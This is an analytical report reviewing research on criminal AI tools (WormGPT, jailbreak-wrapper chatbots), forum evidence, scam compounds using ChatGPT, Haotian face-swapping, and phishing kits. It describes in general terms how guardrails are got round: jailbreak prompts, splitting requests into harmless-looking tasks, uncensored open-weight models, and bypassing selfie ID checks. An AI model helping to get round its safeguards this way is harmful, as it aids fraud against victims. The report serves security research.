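Spammers and fraudsters discuss their tools on web forums, where members also trade stolen data, software and advice. Researchers study these forums because spam itself rarely shows which model wrote it or whether the sender thought the model was worth using. Some researchers buy and test the AI products that members advertise. Others read several years of members' posts about AI.

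### WormGPT

The best-known criminal chatbot began as a post on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, in March 2023. A seller calling himself "Last" promised an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, dates the chatbot's release to June 2023. Access cost €100 a month, €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private installation.

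Krebs on Security (2023) traced the seller of WormGPT to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, who agreed to an interview. He said that WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, and that anyone who tried it could see "no difference from any other uncensored AI". He had also told a potential buyer that it used GPT-J 6B and that he had trained it on data about malware, in a July 2023 forum thread described by the security company SOCRadar.

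If WormGPT's developer was telling the truth, he adapted a free model by fine-tuning it. Sancho and Ciancaglini think WormGPT was probably the only custom language model ever mentioned on Hack Forums. They don't know what data the developer used, so it is unclear how much the extra training changed the model.

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The addresses received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. WormGPT's developer told Krebs on Security that he had about 200 customers. 200 monthly subscriptions would bring in €20,000 (about $22,000), which roughly matches the traced payments.

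Lin's team counted only 84 individual payments, and these are harder to explain. They write that the amounts matched WormGPT's prices, but the Ethereum payments totalled $1,542, or about $27 each, while the cheapest subscription cost €100. Payments also continued for five weeks after 8 August, when sales supposedly stopped. The researchers paid for access and never received it, so some of the revenue may have come from other customers who got nothing.

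Even if every payment was genuine, this was a small business. Its revenue might have paid a few programmers for a few months. By contrast, Kuaia, the Chinese CAPTCHA-solving platform, allegedly made its builder about $1.9 million in a year.

The seller also described WormGPT differently to different people. He told Krebs on Security that it now blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, and that he wanted it to become a respectable tool. Around the same time, he was telling forum members that it could write malware most antivirus programs would miss.

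Hughes and colleagues quote two posts about criminal chatbots without naming the products, and alter the wording to protect forum members. One post, an advertisement from early 2023, matches the WormGPT launch post that Krebs on Security quoted almost word for word, so it was almost certainly for WormGPT. In the other, people claiming to be the developers of a chatbot that had closed complained about their press coverage. They said they had used GPT-J 6B, and that anyone could get the same results or better from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its guardrails).

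This was probably WormGPT as well, since the model, the complaint and the admission all match. The dates conflict, however, because Hughes and colleagues place the post in the second quarter of 2024, while Sancho and Ciancaglini report that WormGPT's author announced its end in August 2023. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that another product, NanoGPT, was on sale by June 2024 and was also claimed to use GPT-J 6B. WormGPT still fits better, because Hughes and colleagues describe the unnamed chatbot as much reported, and SOCRadar counts over a hundred outlets that covered WormGPT. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found fewer than 25 threads about WormGPT at any one time.

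### The models behind the products

WormGPT soon had imitators. For *Malla*, Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models, and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these listings advertised a criminal AI service. They covered 14 products, and one seller had posted 11 of the 25.

The study's often-quoted total of 212 also includes 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can set up a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. Most of the 212 were therefore not for sale, and many were little more than a saved prompt. The researchers sent each candidate a set of malicious requests, each three times, and counted it if it gave at least one usable answer.

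Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 commercial products, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three other sellers (of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT) took payment and sent nothing, and another refused to deal with the researchers after they asked too many questions. Ten paid orders are too few to estimate a rate of cheating, though three failures in ten is far below the 80 percent of cheats in Herley and Florêncio's example.

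The researchers then identified the models by reading source code, watching network traffic and checking the chatbots' web pages. For three products they also trained a classifier to recognise each model's typical answers. They found eight models behind the products they could examine. OpenAI and Anthropic hosted six of them, and the other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were open-weight models derived from Meta's Llama. Of the 198 free chatbots, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two used an open-weight model.

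Almost all of these products therefore sent their customers' requests through the servers of an AI company, which could have logged them. But the logs would probably have shown the account of the seller or the chatbot website, not the customer's. An AI company could also shut a product down without knowing it existed. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024.

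Lin and colleagues tested the nine products with requests taken mostly from the sellers' own advertisements. The table covers seven of them. Code "compiled" if it had no syntax errors that would stop it from running, and an email passed if it was easy to read and a commercial spam filter accepted it.

| Product | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Code that compiled | Phishing emails that passed |
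|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% |

The other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were jailbreak prompts that sold for ten of Hack Forums' own tokens. They did poorly too.

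Price did not reflect quality, as one would expect in a market where buyers can't inspect the goods. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse on both tests than Evil-GPT, which cost a one-time $10. BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, so the large differences between them must have come mainly from the instructions their sellers had added. WolfGPT succeeded with emails because its emails averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the others, and shorter emails contain fewer of the words that the filter looks for.

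The researchers asked the products for programs that would exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system. Twenty-two of the programs compiled, but none worked when the researchers ran them against a copy of the system. Eight only printed a description of the flaw, and another eight fetched a web page about it. Some products did better against a training program with simple, deliberate flaws, where seven of 39 attempts succeeded.

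The phishing messages were also unimpressive. In an online survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78 percent of these products' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of those written before GPT-3.5. For fake websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the AI-written emails urgently demanded account details or money, as the sellers' sample requests specified, while most of the older ones used subtler approaches, such as a fake invoice or job offer. Participants also saw no sender addresses or links.

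These products ran on models from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what a wrapper could do with a current model. They are better evidence about the sellers, because none whose products the researchers could examine, apart from WormGPT's developer, seems to have built or trained his own model. Sancho and Ciancaglini had reached a similar view of FraudGPT and three products sold alongside it, arguing that no small group could have developed four custom models at once. They suspected the products were wrappers around ChatGPT or Google's Bard, running on stolen accounts.

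### What forum members used AI for

To learn what the sellers' potential customers did with AI, Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "model" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

Many of these threads have little to do with AI, since people also use words like "model" for other things. The researchers had a language model sort all the threads, and it put 97.3 percent outside its categories for AI-assisted coding and hacking. They then closely read the 2,603 threads the model had picked out and another 600 drawn at random or by topic, for a total of 3,203. Four-fifths of this sample was chosen for being about coding. The researchers found that the model's selection gave a misleading picture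 of what members mostly did, and used the other 600 threads to correct it. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Members had the most success with AI in businesses that already depended on producing huge amounts of cheap material. Some earn advertising money from websites they push up Google's rankings, and they now use language models to fill those sites with text more cheaply. From 2024, they complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, or reading Google's AI summaries without clicking through. Many responded by producing even more pages.

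A few members were trying to get chatbots to mention their brands. One said he owned over 30 percent of the sources ChatGPT used to answer questions on one subject, but that this had brought him no extra visitors.

Other members used AI to run social media bots, write e-books, promote cryptocurrencies and talk to the victims of romance scams. These schemes often made only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. For example, someone running bots had to introduce automated posts slowly and vary their timing, or the platform would notice. Some members reported using cloned voices and generated images in romance scams and to sell sexual content. Others thought customers had grown so used to chatbots that a real person could charge more.

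Coding assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program, and many of the success stories came from forum members' legitimate jobs and hobbies. Beginners benefited much less because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong. Ready-made scripts were also easy to find and known to work. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with an AI model's help, another replied that malware like this would give security analysts very little work.

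Forum members talked a lot about criminal chatbots, but there was little evidence that they used them. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime in general terms. Hughes and colleagues compare this to buying hacker gadgets as a way of taking part in hacker culture. Interest in these products has declined since early 2024.

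An earlier study co-written by the criminologist Benoît Dupont reached much the same conclusion. According to Hughes and colleagues, it examined 160 forum threads that security companies had collected. It found that members mostly tried to jailbreak or adopt mainstream AI tools, and very few had any success with custom criminal ones.

### Guardrails and open-weight models

Hughes and colleagues describe their paper as critical of AI, but say they were surprised to find "compelling evidence" that guardrails work. Early on, forum members easily found jailbreaks for the main chatbots. After late 2024, they complained that new ones were rare and usually lasted a few days or a week. Anyone who wanted to automate a business around a jailbroken chatbot would have had to keep replacing the jailbreak.

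This mostly affects beginners who ask for something openly criminal. A skilled programmer can split a project into harmless-looking tasks, and a spammer like AkiraBot's operator only needs polite marketing messages. Forum members also resold chatbot accounts and offered to help people get around bans, so the name in a provider's logs may belong to someone who has never used the account.

Prices can also show whether guardrails have an effect. In 2023, one forum member offered to make fake nude images of women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues argue that people would not pay for this if they could easily make the images themselves, and suggest tracking such prices over time. In early 2026, users of Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions, which would have removed most of the reason to pay.

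Some forum members turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because no company can update the copy on their computer. They found these models slower and much less capable than hosted ones, and needed expensive hardware to run them. Newer open-weight models have since reduced that disadvantage.

Models without guardrails are easy to find. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues mapped how 17,104 language models on the sharing site Hugging Face were derived from one another, and classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored. But the label covers any model without proper safeguards, including general-purpose models whose developers never added any. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has been downloaded over 19 million times. Most of the 52 web applications they found running on uncensored models offered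 erotic role-play, and only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

The same study searched three forums for the names of these models. Only 32 of the 16,106 listings were relevant. Twenty promoted applications such as WormGPT, and in the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a free substitute at home. Anyone who can follow those instructions doesn't need to pay a seller for a subscription. The search would miss members who didn't name the model they used, so the true number of home-built chatbots may be much higher.

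### What forum silence can mean

Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of using AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own) to run botnets, set up servers or launder money. They infer a lack of disruption partly from this absence, arguing that successful methods normally lead to guides, tools and services for sale, and that members who could show real gains would have every reason to boast.

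The researchers' own interpretation of the discussion about AI-written articles weakens this argument. That discussion peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily, which they think may have happened because the methods worked and people stopped asking for advice. Yet they treat the lack of discussion of AI in other crimes as evidence that criminals aren't using it much. Either interpretation could be right in a given case. The researchers had other evidence that people were using AI to write articles, such as members describing their routines, but they would have missed an equally successful group that never discussed its methods in public.

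Some forum members made the same point. In a 2023 discussion of AI-generated influencers, one wrote that the few who succeed "would never want to attract any attention". Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not include invitation-only groups, and that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram.

The topic modelling, which groups threads with similar content, is also least reliable for finding anything new. When the researchers checked it on six forum sections devoted to AI, it failed to place 43.7 percent of the threads in any topic. A topic needed at least ten similar threads, so a technique that only three people had discussed would not have been assigned to one. The close reading might have caught it, but only if the sample included one of those threads.

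At least one product seems to contradict their finding that no serious criminal tool for sale included a language model. Sancho and Ciancaglini report that GoMailPro's developer announced in April 2023 that he had added ChatGPT to the program, which is used mainly by criminals to send spam, to help customers write emails. They could not confirm that the feature worked. If it did, spammers could have started using a language model without visiting a forum to ask about one, much as Xrumer's users started using human CAPTCHA solvers after an update.

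Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a discussion site accessible only through the anonymity network Tor. They searched these for 32 AI-related terms and found matches in 0.30 percent of the content. Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT were mentioned 109 times in all.

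The researchers divided the communities into six stages of a fraud, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the proceeds.

| Stage | Posts and comments that mention AI | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

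Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with AI being mentioned in at most about one post or comment in a hundred. Their description of its spread as rapid is better supported, since mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29 a month afterwards. Members discussing bank fraud first mentioned AI in May 2024, and those discussing money laundering in February 2025. The researchers treat these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning the technical discussions could give. But the dates rest on only three and five mentions, respectively, so one earlier post could have changed either date by months.

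Their search terms for Dread were too narrow. The list did not include the word "AI" on its own, so a fraudster who wrote that he "used AI" without naming a product would not have been counted. Hughes and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their terms were so broad that they caught many irrelevant threads. The true share on Dread is probably above 0.30 percent, but it would have to be many times higher for AI to be a major subject on the forum.

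The paper on Dread came out in November 2026, but its data end in January, so neither large study covers how criminals have used the models released since. The near absence of agents is the finding most likely to be out of date, because models have become much better at completing long tasks without help. In 2025, forum members complained mostly about the need for constant correction and supervision.

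### Security companies and academics

Security companies have often described criminal AI as more dangerous than the academic studies suggest. SlashNext, which sells AI-based security software, asked WormGPT to write a fraudulent email to an employee and called the result "remarkably persuasive", as quoted by Krebs on Security. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that WormGPT marked language models' formal entry into crime-as-a-service and gave many more criminals access to effective tools.

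These companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that this gives them a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. SlashNext's evidence was a single email. Products sold by subscription may also be ineffective, and several of the products that Lin and colleagues obtained could barely write working code.

But some security companies are less alarmed. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reports that many forum members were sceptical of AI and had the same problems with it as everyone else. Sancho and Ciancaglini conclude that generative AI had not disrupted the criminal underground the way it had legitimate industry. Both companies would have had a commercial reason to say otherwise, which makes their judgements more credible.

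Sancho and Ciancaglini nevertheless conclude that ChatGPT had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal, because anyone could now write malware without knowing how to code. This is their real disagreement with Hughes and colleagues. Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote in ChatGPT's first year and reasoned partly from what the model could do. Hughes and colleagues had three years of posts by people who had tried, and the beginners among them mostly failed, so the forum evidence is stronger on coding up to the end of 2025.

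The academics also have leanings. Hughes and colleagues call scenarios in which AI systems escape human control "effectively science fiction", and their main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic". Someone with that outlook may be quicker to accept silence as evidence that nothing is happening. But academics do not always play down the threat. *Malla*, for example, describes WormGPT's $28,325 as "staggering".

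The two groups also see different parts of the problem. Forum researchers learn what members say but not how many attacks reach a victim, while companies that filter email see the attacks themselves. Barracuda, one such company, estimated that language models wrote 51 percent of spam by April 2025, a figure that would have been very hard to guess from forum discussions of criminal chatbots. The findings are compatible, because a spammer who wants ordinary advertising text can get it from a mainstream model and has no reason to buy WormGPT.

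## Field evidence from scam operations and fraud toolmakers

Large fraud gangs hire staff and buy from suppliers they know, so their methods may never be discussed on open forums. Outsiders learn about them mostly from workers who got out, journalists who posed as customers, companies that trace cryptocurrency, and police. Some of these gangs employ thousands of people to type messages all day. If criminals anywhere are replacing workers with language models, these gangs are likely to be among them.

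### The people who type the messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of a fraud they call romance-baiting for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). A scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gangs run the fraud from guarded compounds, mostly in South-East Asia. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 people in more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field.

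The gangs divide the work into three stages. Workers first message strangers in bulk and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They then chat with the remaining targets every day to win their trust. Once a target is ready to invest, senior staff take over and extract the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages.

Gressel and colleagues describe this 87 percent as labour that language models could readily take over. But the figure is a headcount from one division and does not measure how much of the text is scripted. One worker said the job was to copy and paste scripted dialogue, yet had also received long training in emotional manipulation. The share of messages copied straight from a script could be much lower than 87 percent.

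From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Most workers used ChatGPT to polish drafts, translate messages and suggest replies to victims. Fewer than 35 percent described more ambitious experiments, such as one worker using a model to carry on several conversations at once.

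OpenAI could therefore have logged much of this text, but a request to make a message sound warmer is little sign of a scam. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, on 250 artificial conversations that imitated the first two stages of the scam. None of the filters recognised any of them as a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 percent, but only because it misclassified harmless remarks as something like harassment. Meta's filter did catch 97.6 percent of fake tax demands, which contain open threats. A language model wrote all these conversations, so real ones might contain clearer warning signs.

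### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win someone's trust without a worker's help. They built a chat partner from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with it and with a human partner, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

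The program persuaded ten volunteers (46 percent), while the human partners persuaded four (18 percent). Volunteers also rated the program higher on trust and sent it most of their messages. One volunteer later described chatting with it as "almost addictive".

With so few volunteers, the difference in installations could be luck. If the two kinds of partner were equally persuasive, a gap this large would still appear between 3 and 18 percent of the time, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The partners also recommended different apps, with the program suggesting a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game. The evidence for a difference in trust is stronger (p = 0.007).

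The human partners were also a weak comparison because they were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers expect real scammers, with months of practice, to do better. Volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas most strangers who receive a scammer's first message can ignore it. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

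After learning that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because nearly all the volunteers who became suspicious during the week had dismissed their suspicions. But the result could also mean that the signs were noticeable and that a warning at the start would have protected most of the volunteers.

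The trial is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendly conversation for a week with people who did not expect to be talking to a model. It is much weaker evidence that the model was better at this than a scammer.

### Why the compounds still use people

None of the insiders reported an operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage, let alone a whole scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each request.

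Forced labour may cost a compound less per message than a language model, even though generated text is cheap. In a hypothetical case, a worker who costs $500 a month and sends 1,000 messages a day costs about 1.7 cents per message. A program that rereads a long conversation before every reply, and calls a model several times to write it, could easily have cost more than that in 2025. Compounds also recover some of their costs by charging workers inflated prices for basic amenities, and one insider recalled a bill for "breathing seaside air".

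The comparison can change quickly, because models of a given ability keep getting cheaper to run. A ninefold fall in price would cut a cost of five cents per reply to about half a cent. Police raids also make labour more expensive, and software doesn't need a dormitory that police could raid. For these reasons, Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to automate the first two stages eventually. They expect people to keep handling the last stage, because it is short, a mistake can waste weeks of work, and gangs already reserve it for their best staff.

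The interviews would probably miss a gang that had already automated fully, because the researchers found most of their interviewees through organisations that help trafficking survivors, and such a gang would have no trafficked workers. The interviews are strong evidence that many compounds still relied on people in 2025, but they do little to show that every gang still did.

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes AI making forced workers more productive. It follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people, using software built on American companies' AI models, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons.

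Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. At 100 new people a day, he would have chatted with only 3,000 that month, so most of the 50,000 probably received little more than an opening message. Automation seems to have helped most with finding victims, but he still did the chatting himself.

Scam operations still relied on human workers in the second half of 2026. Fortune (2026), reporting on a July assessment by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), describes hundreds of scam compounds across South-East Asia. In September UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, wrote that many of the industry's workers had been trafficked from dozens of countries. That summer, OpenAI banned accounts that a group in Poipet, Cambodia, had used for romance and investment fraud, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI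 says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

None of this shows whether gangs now need fewer workers for each dollar they steal, and neither do UNODC's loss estimates. UNODC (2024) estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) reports a UNODC estimate of as much as $114.1 billion for 2025, but that figure also covers Australia and New Zealand. Even if AI lets each worker bring in more money, gangs might not use fewer workers, because they would have a reason to acquire more for as long as they can find new victims.

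### What the toolmakers sell

Scam compounds buy much of their technology. One trafficking survivor told Gressel's team that a copy of a fake investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. Other suppliers sell tools for impersonating people and companies and forging documents.

| Product | What it automates | Price | Main customers | Core technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haotian AI | Changing the user's face during a live video call | $1,998 a year, plus $498 per custom face | Scam compounds and other fraudsters who make video calls | An open face-swapping model |
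| OnlyFake | Making pictures of identity documents | $15 each | People opening accounts under false names, including money launderers | Unknown; the seller claimed "neural networks" |
| Outsider | Building fake websites that steal card details and passwords | $88 a week or $200 a month | Fraudsters with little technical skill | Ready-made templates, plus instructions for using a hosted model |
| Darcula | Copying a real company's website and adding a form that steals data | Subscription | Fraudsters with little technical skill | Its own copying tool, plus an unnamed AI model |
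| Lighthouse | Much the same as Outsider | Weekly to permanent licences | Fraudsters with little technical skill | Ready-made templates, with no reported AI feature |

### Haotian AI

A victim deceived by a photograph may ask for a video call. Compounds used to rely on stand-ins for these calls, but Gressel's interviewees said brief calls with a swapped face were routine by 2025. Their accounts are better evidence of use than an often-quoted UNODC figure. UNODC found that mentions of deepfakes aimed at criminal groups rose by more than 600 percent in the first half of 2024 on the platforms it monitored, but much of that increase could have been advertising.

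Joseph Cox, a reporter, bought Haotian AI, one of the best-known products, in the spring of 2026 and described it in 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*. The sellers took weeks to answer him properly, then asked for proof that he had a powerful enough gaming computer. A technician installed the program by remote control in a few minutes. Haotian's staff made a model of Cox's face from his selfies the same day and set up a private chat group for technical support.

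The quality of the face swap depended heavily on who used it. Cox's face looked stretched and unconvincing on a security researcher who had a different build and was sitting in a dim hotel room. A second man, whose face was closer in shape to Cox's, produced a version that Cox thought could fool people, even over a café's public Wi-Fi. The swap still worked when the man pinched his cheek or covered an eye, but the picture warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face.

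Chongluadao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), a translated copy of Cox's article, cites evidence about Haotian's customers from the company Chainalysis. Chainalysis traced more than $4 million to Haotian's cryptocurrency wallets since October 2023, and found that Haotian used those wallets to deal heavily with money launderers and suppliers of other scam services. Haotian also offered to install its software in person in parts of Cambodia. In April 2026 it began advertising a way past the selfie checks that companies use to confirm a new customer's identity. These checks are similar to the face logins that the Hangzhou gang had defeated two years earlier.

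The $4 million in traced income would pay for about 1,600 one-year licences with one custom face each. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* quotes an advertisement claiming that the company has "hundreds of programmers" in research and development, but the traced income is far too small to support that many. It comes to about $1.6 million a year, or $8,000 each for 200 programmers if they received all of it. Chainalysis may not have found every wallet, but the claim is probably exaggerated.

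### Whether fraud improved face-swapping

Haotian's files suggest that fraudsters' money has not pushed face-swapping forward, even though few other customers need to pass for another person in a live conversation. Tom Cross of the security company GetReal examined the files for Cox and found several popular AI libraries that pick out a face, swap it and clean up the result. The software swapped faces with "inswapper", a model that anyone can download and that many open-source programs use.

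The company InsightFace develops inswapper and sells a separate version to businesses. It told Cox that the free version was for research only and that it could not control what anonymous users did with published code. Chainalysis's findings do not link Haotian's income to InsightFace.

Open work on face-swapping goes back further still. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) cites face-swapping projects that a programmer using the name "shaoanlu" posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2018 and 2019. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) lists Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that swaps faces in real time, and dates it to 2023. Haotian's first traced payments came in October 2023, so it is unclear from these dates whether Deep-Live-Cam or Haotian's product was available first. Haotian may also have used a different model in 2023 from the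 one Cross found in 2026.

*The Real-Time Deepfake Romance Scams Have Arrived* (Burgess, 2024) described scammers known as "Yahoo Boys" making live calls with a false face using widely available software, so fraudsters did not need Haotian for this. Cox judged Haotian's results clearly better than those from the tools Nigerian scammers used, but he did not run a free program on the same computer with the same two faces. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from Haotian's programming and how much from better hardware, lighting and choice of stand-in.

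Haotian's best claim to a technical improvement is its handling of a hand in front of the face. According to Frank on Fraud, Haotian promoted this feature after Hong Kong police advised people to test callers by asking them to wave a hand. Fraud demand seems to have shaped the product here, because the sellers responded to a specific defence. But the feature still had trouble with spread fingers in 2026, and it is unknown whether Haotian wrote it or took it from an open library.

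Charles Fross, co-author of a 2025 study, told Cox that the deepfake detector Xception was right about 89 percent of the time on control samples but classified almost all of Haotian's output as genuine. A detector can fail because a fake is unusually good, or only because it differs from the fakes the detector was trained on, so this is weak evidence of an advance.

Customers pay mostly for service. Haotian's staff installed the program, prepared the face, explained how to connect it to WhatsApp and Zoom, and stayed available for questions. The interface has simple controls for changing the nose or jaw and removing acne. Because the seller has adapted the technology, it can spread to scammers who are good at deceiving people but can't set up open-source software, and they can now use a live face swap. Several competitors offer similar products, one at a similar price, as one would expect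 if the core software is free to everyone.

The program also runs on the customer's own computer, so no AI company receives the video or can withdraw the model. Zoom, WhatsApp or Teams could still look for signs of a swapped face during the call. Telegram, where Haotian finds its customers, could interrupt sales. Haotian's official channel there disappeared in December 2025 after a journalist asked Telegram about it, but Cox bought the software a few months later.

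### OnlyFake's documents

Face checks usually come with a request for an identity document, and OnlyFake sold pictures of fake ones. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* reported in 2024 that the site charged $15 and produced a convincing document almost instantly. Customers could choose a driving licence from any US state or a passport from one of dozens of countries. They could also choose whether the picture looked like a scan or a photograph of a card lying on a table.

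The site's creator, a 27-year-old Ukrainian named Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty to a fraud conspiracy in February 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reported in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* that the site produced at least 10,000 documents between about 2021 and 2024 and sold them in packages of up to 1,000. Customers used them to get past identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

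Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the business, which is the price of 80,000 documents at $15 each. Prosecutors gave only a minimum figure, 10,000, so the real number may be several times higher. Customers also paid in cryptocurrency, and a rise in its value after the sales may explain part of the gap.

It is uncertain whether OnlyFake used AI at all. The claim about "neural networks" came from the site, and the prosecutors' press release does not mention AI. Brush (2026), in *'OnlyFake' Website Operator Cops To $1.2M ID Fraud Scheme*, reports that prosecutors called the site AI-driven at the plea hearing, but they may only have been repeating the seller's description. A program that fills in a template and pastes it onto a photograph of a table could offer the same options. The site also seems to have opened in about 2021, before good image generators were widely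 available. An expert could settle the question by examining the seized code. Until someone publishes such an analysis, OnlyFake is evidence of cheap automated forgery but not of any particular AI capability.

### Phishing kits

A phishing kit gives a fraudster everything needed to run a fake website that steals card numbers or passwords. Outsider, the kit in Google's lawsuit over the misuse of Gemini, has better-documented AI features than most kits. According to The Hacker News (2026), it came with more than 290 templates imitating trusted organisations and showed the fraudster what victims typed in real time. Separate groups supplied lists of targets, sent the text messages and turned stolen cards into money.

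Outsider's sellers gave customers step-by-step instructions for having Gemini or another model write an ordinary-looking web page, which the kit then turned into a fraudulent one. The sellers did not build or host an AI model themselves. Customers' requests looked like harmless programming questions, so guardrails would have had as little to detect as they did with AkiraBot.

Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* puts the losses "in the millions", while the FBI estimates $1.9 billion from 3.87 million stolen cards since July 2023. The FBI's estimate works out at about $491 per card, so the FBI may have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount instead of adding up actual thefts. Neither estimate separates sites that used AI-written code from those that used the ready-made templates, so neither shows how much AI added to the losses.

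From early 2025, customers of the phishing kit Darcula could enter the address of a real company's website and get an editable copy. In April 2025 the developers added a generative AI feature to the kit that writes the form for stealing data and translates it into other languages. According to Netcraft's *AI-Enabled Darcula-Suite Makes Phishing Kits More Accessible, Easier to Deploy*, a novice can now create a customised phishing site in minutes. But the copying tool already did the hardest part without generative AI. The new feature probably matters most to fraudsters who want to imitate a small local company in a language they don't speak.

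Netcraft sells protection against such sites. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, reports a similar warning from the company Human Security, which says AI is making it much easier to start a scam phone farm, a bank of handsets under one operator's control. Both companies claim that AI lowers barriers for newcomers. Counting newcomers before and after the AI features arrived would test this.

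The Lighthouse phishing kit is a useful comparison because it became huge without any reported AI feature. Krebs on Security (2025) describes Google's lawsuit against 25 unnamed people over the kit, which Google says harmed more than a million people in 120 countries. That is up to ten times as many victims as Outsider had by Google's counts, though the counts may not be comparable. Templates had made phishing easy for beginners before anyone added a language model. Schneier on Security's *Scam USPS and E-Z Pass Texts and Websites* quotes the complaint's description of "hundreds of templates for fake websites" and tools for setting up their addresses.

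Investigators may also learn more from a kit's sales records than from an AI company's logs. Google would have seen scattered requests for ordinary web pages, from accounts that might not be in the fraudsters' real names. The FBI obtained information about Outsider's customers from the Telegram bot that sold them licences.

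## Laboratory tests of AI on CAPTCHAs and phishing

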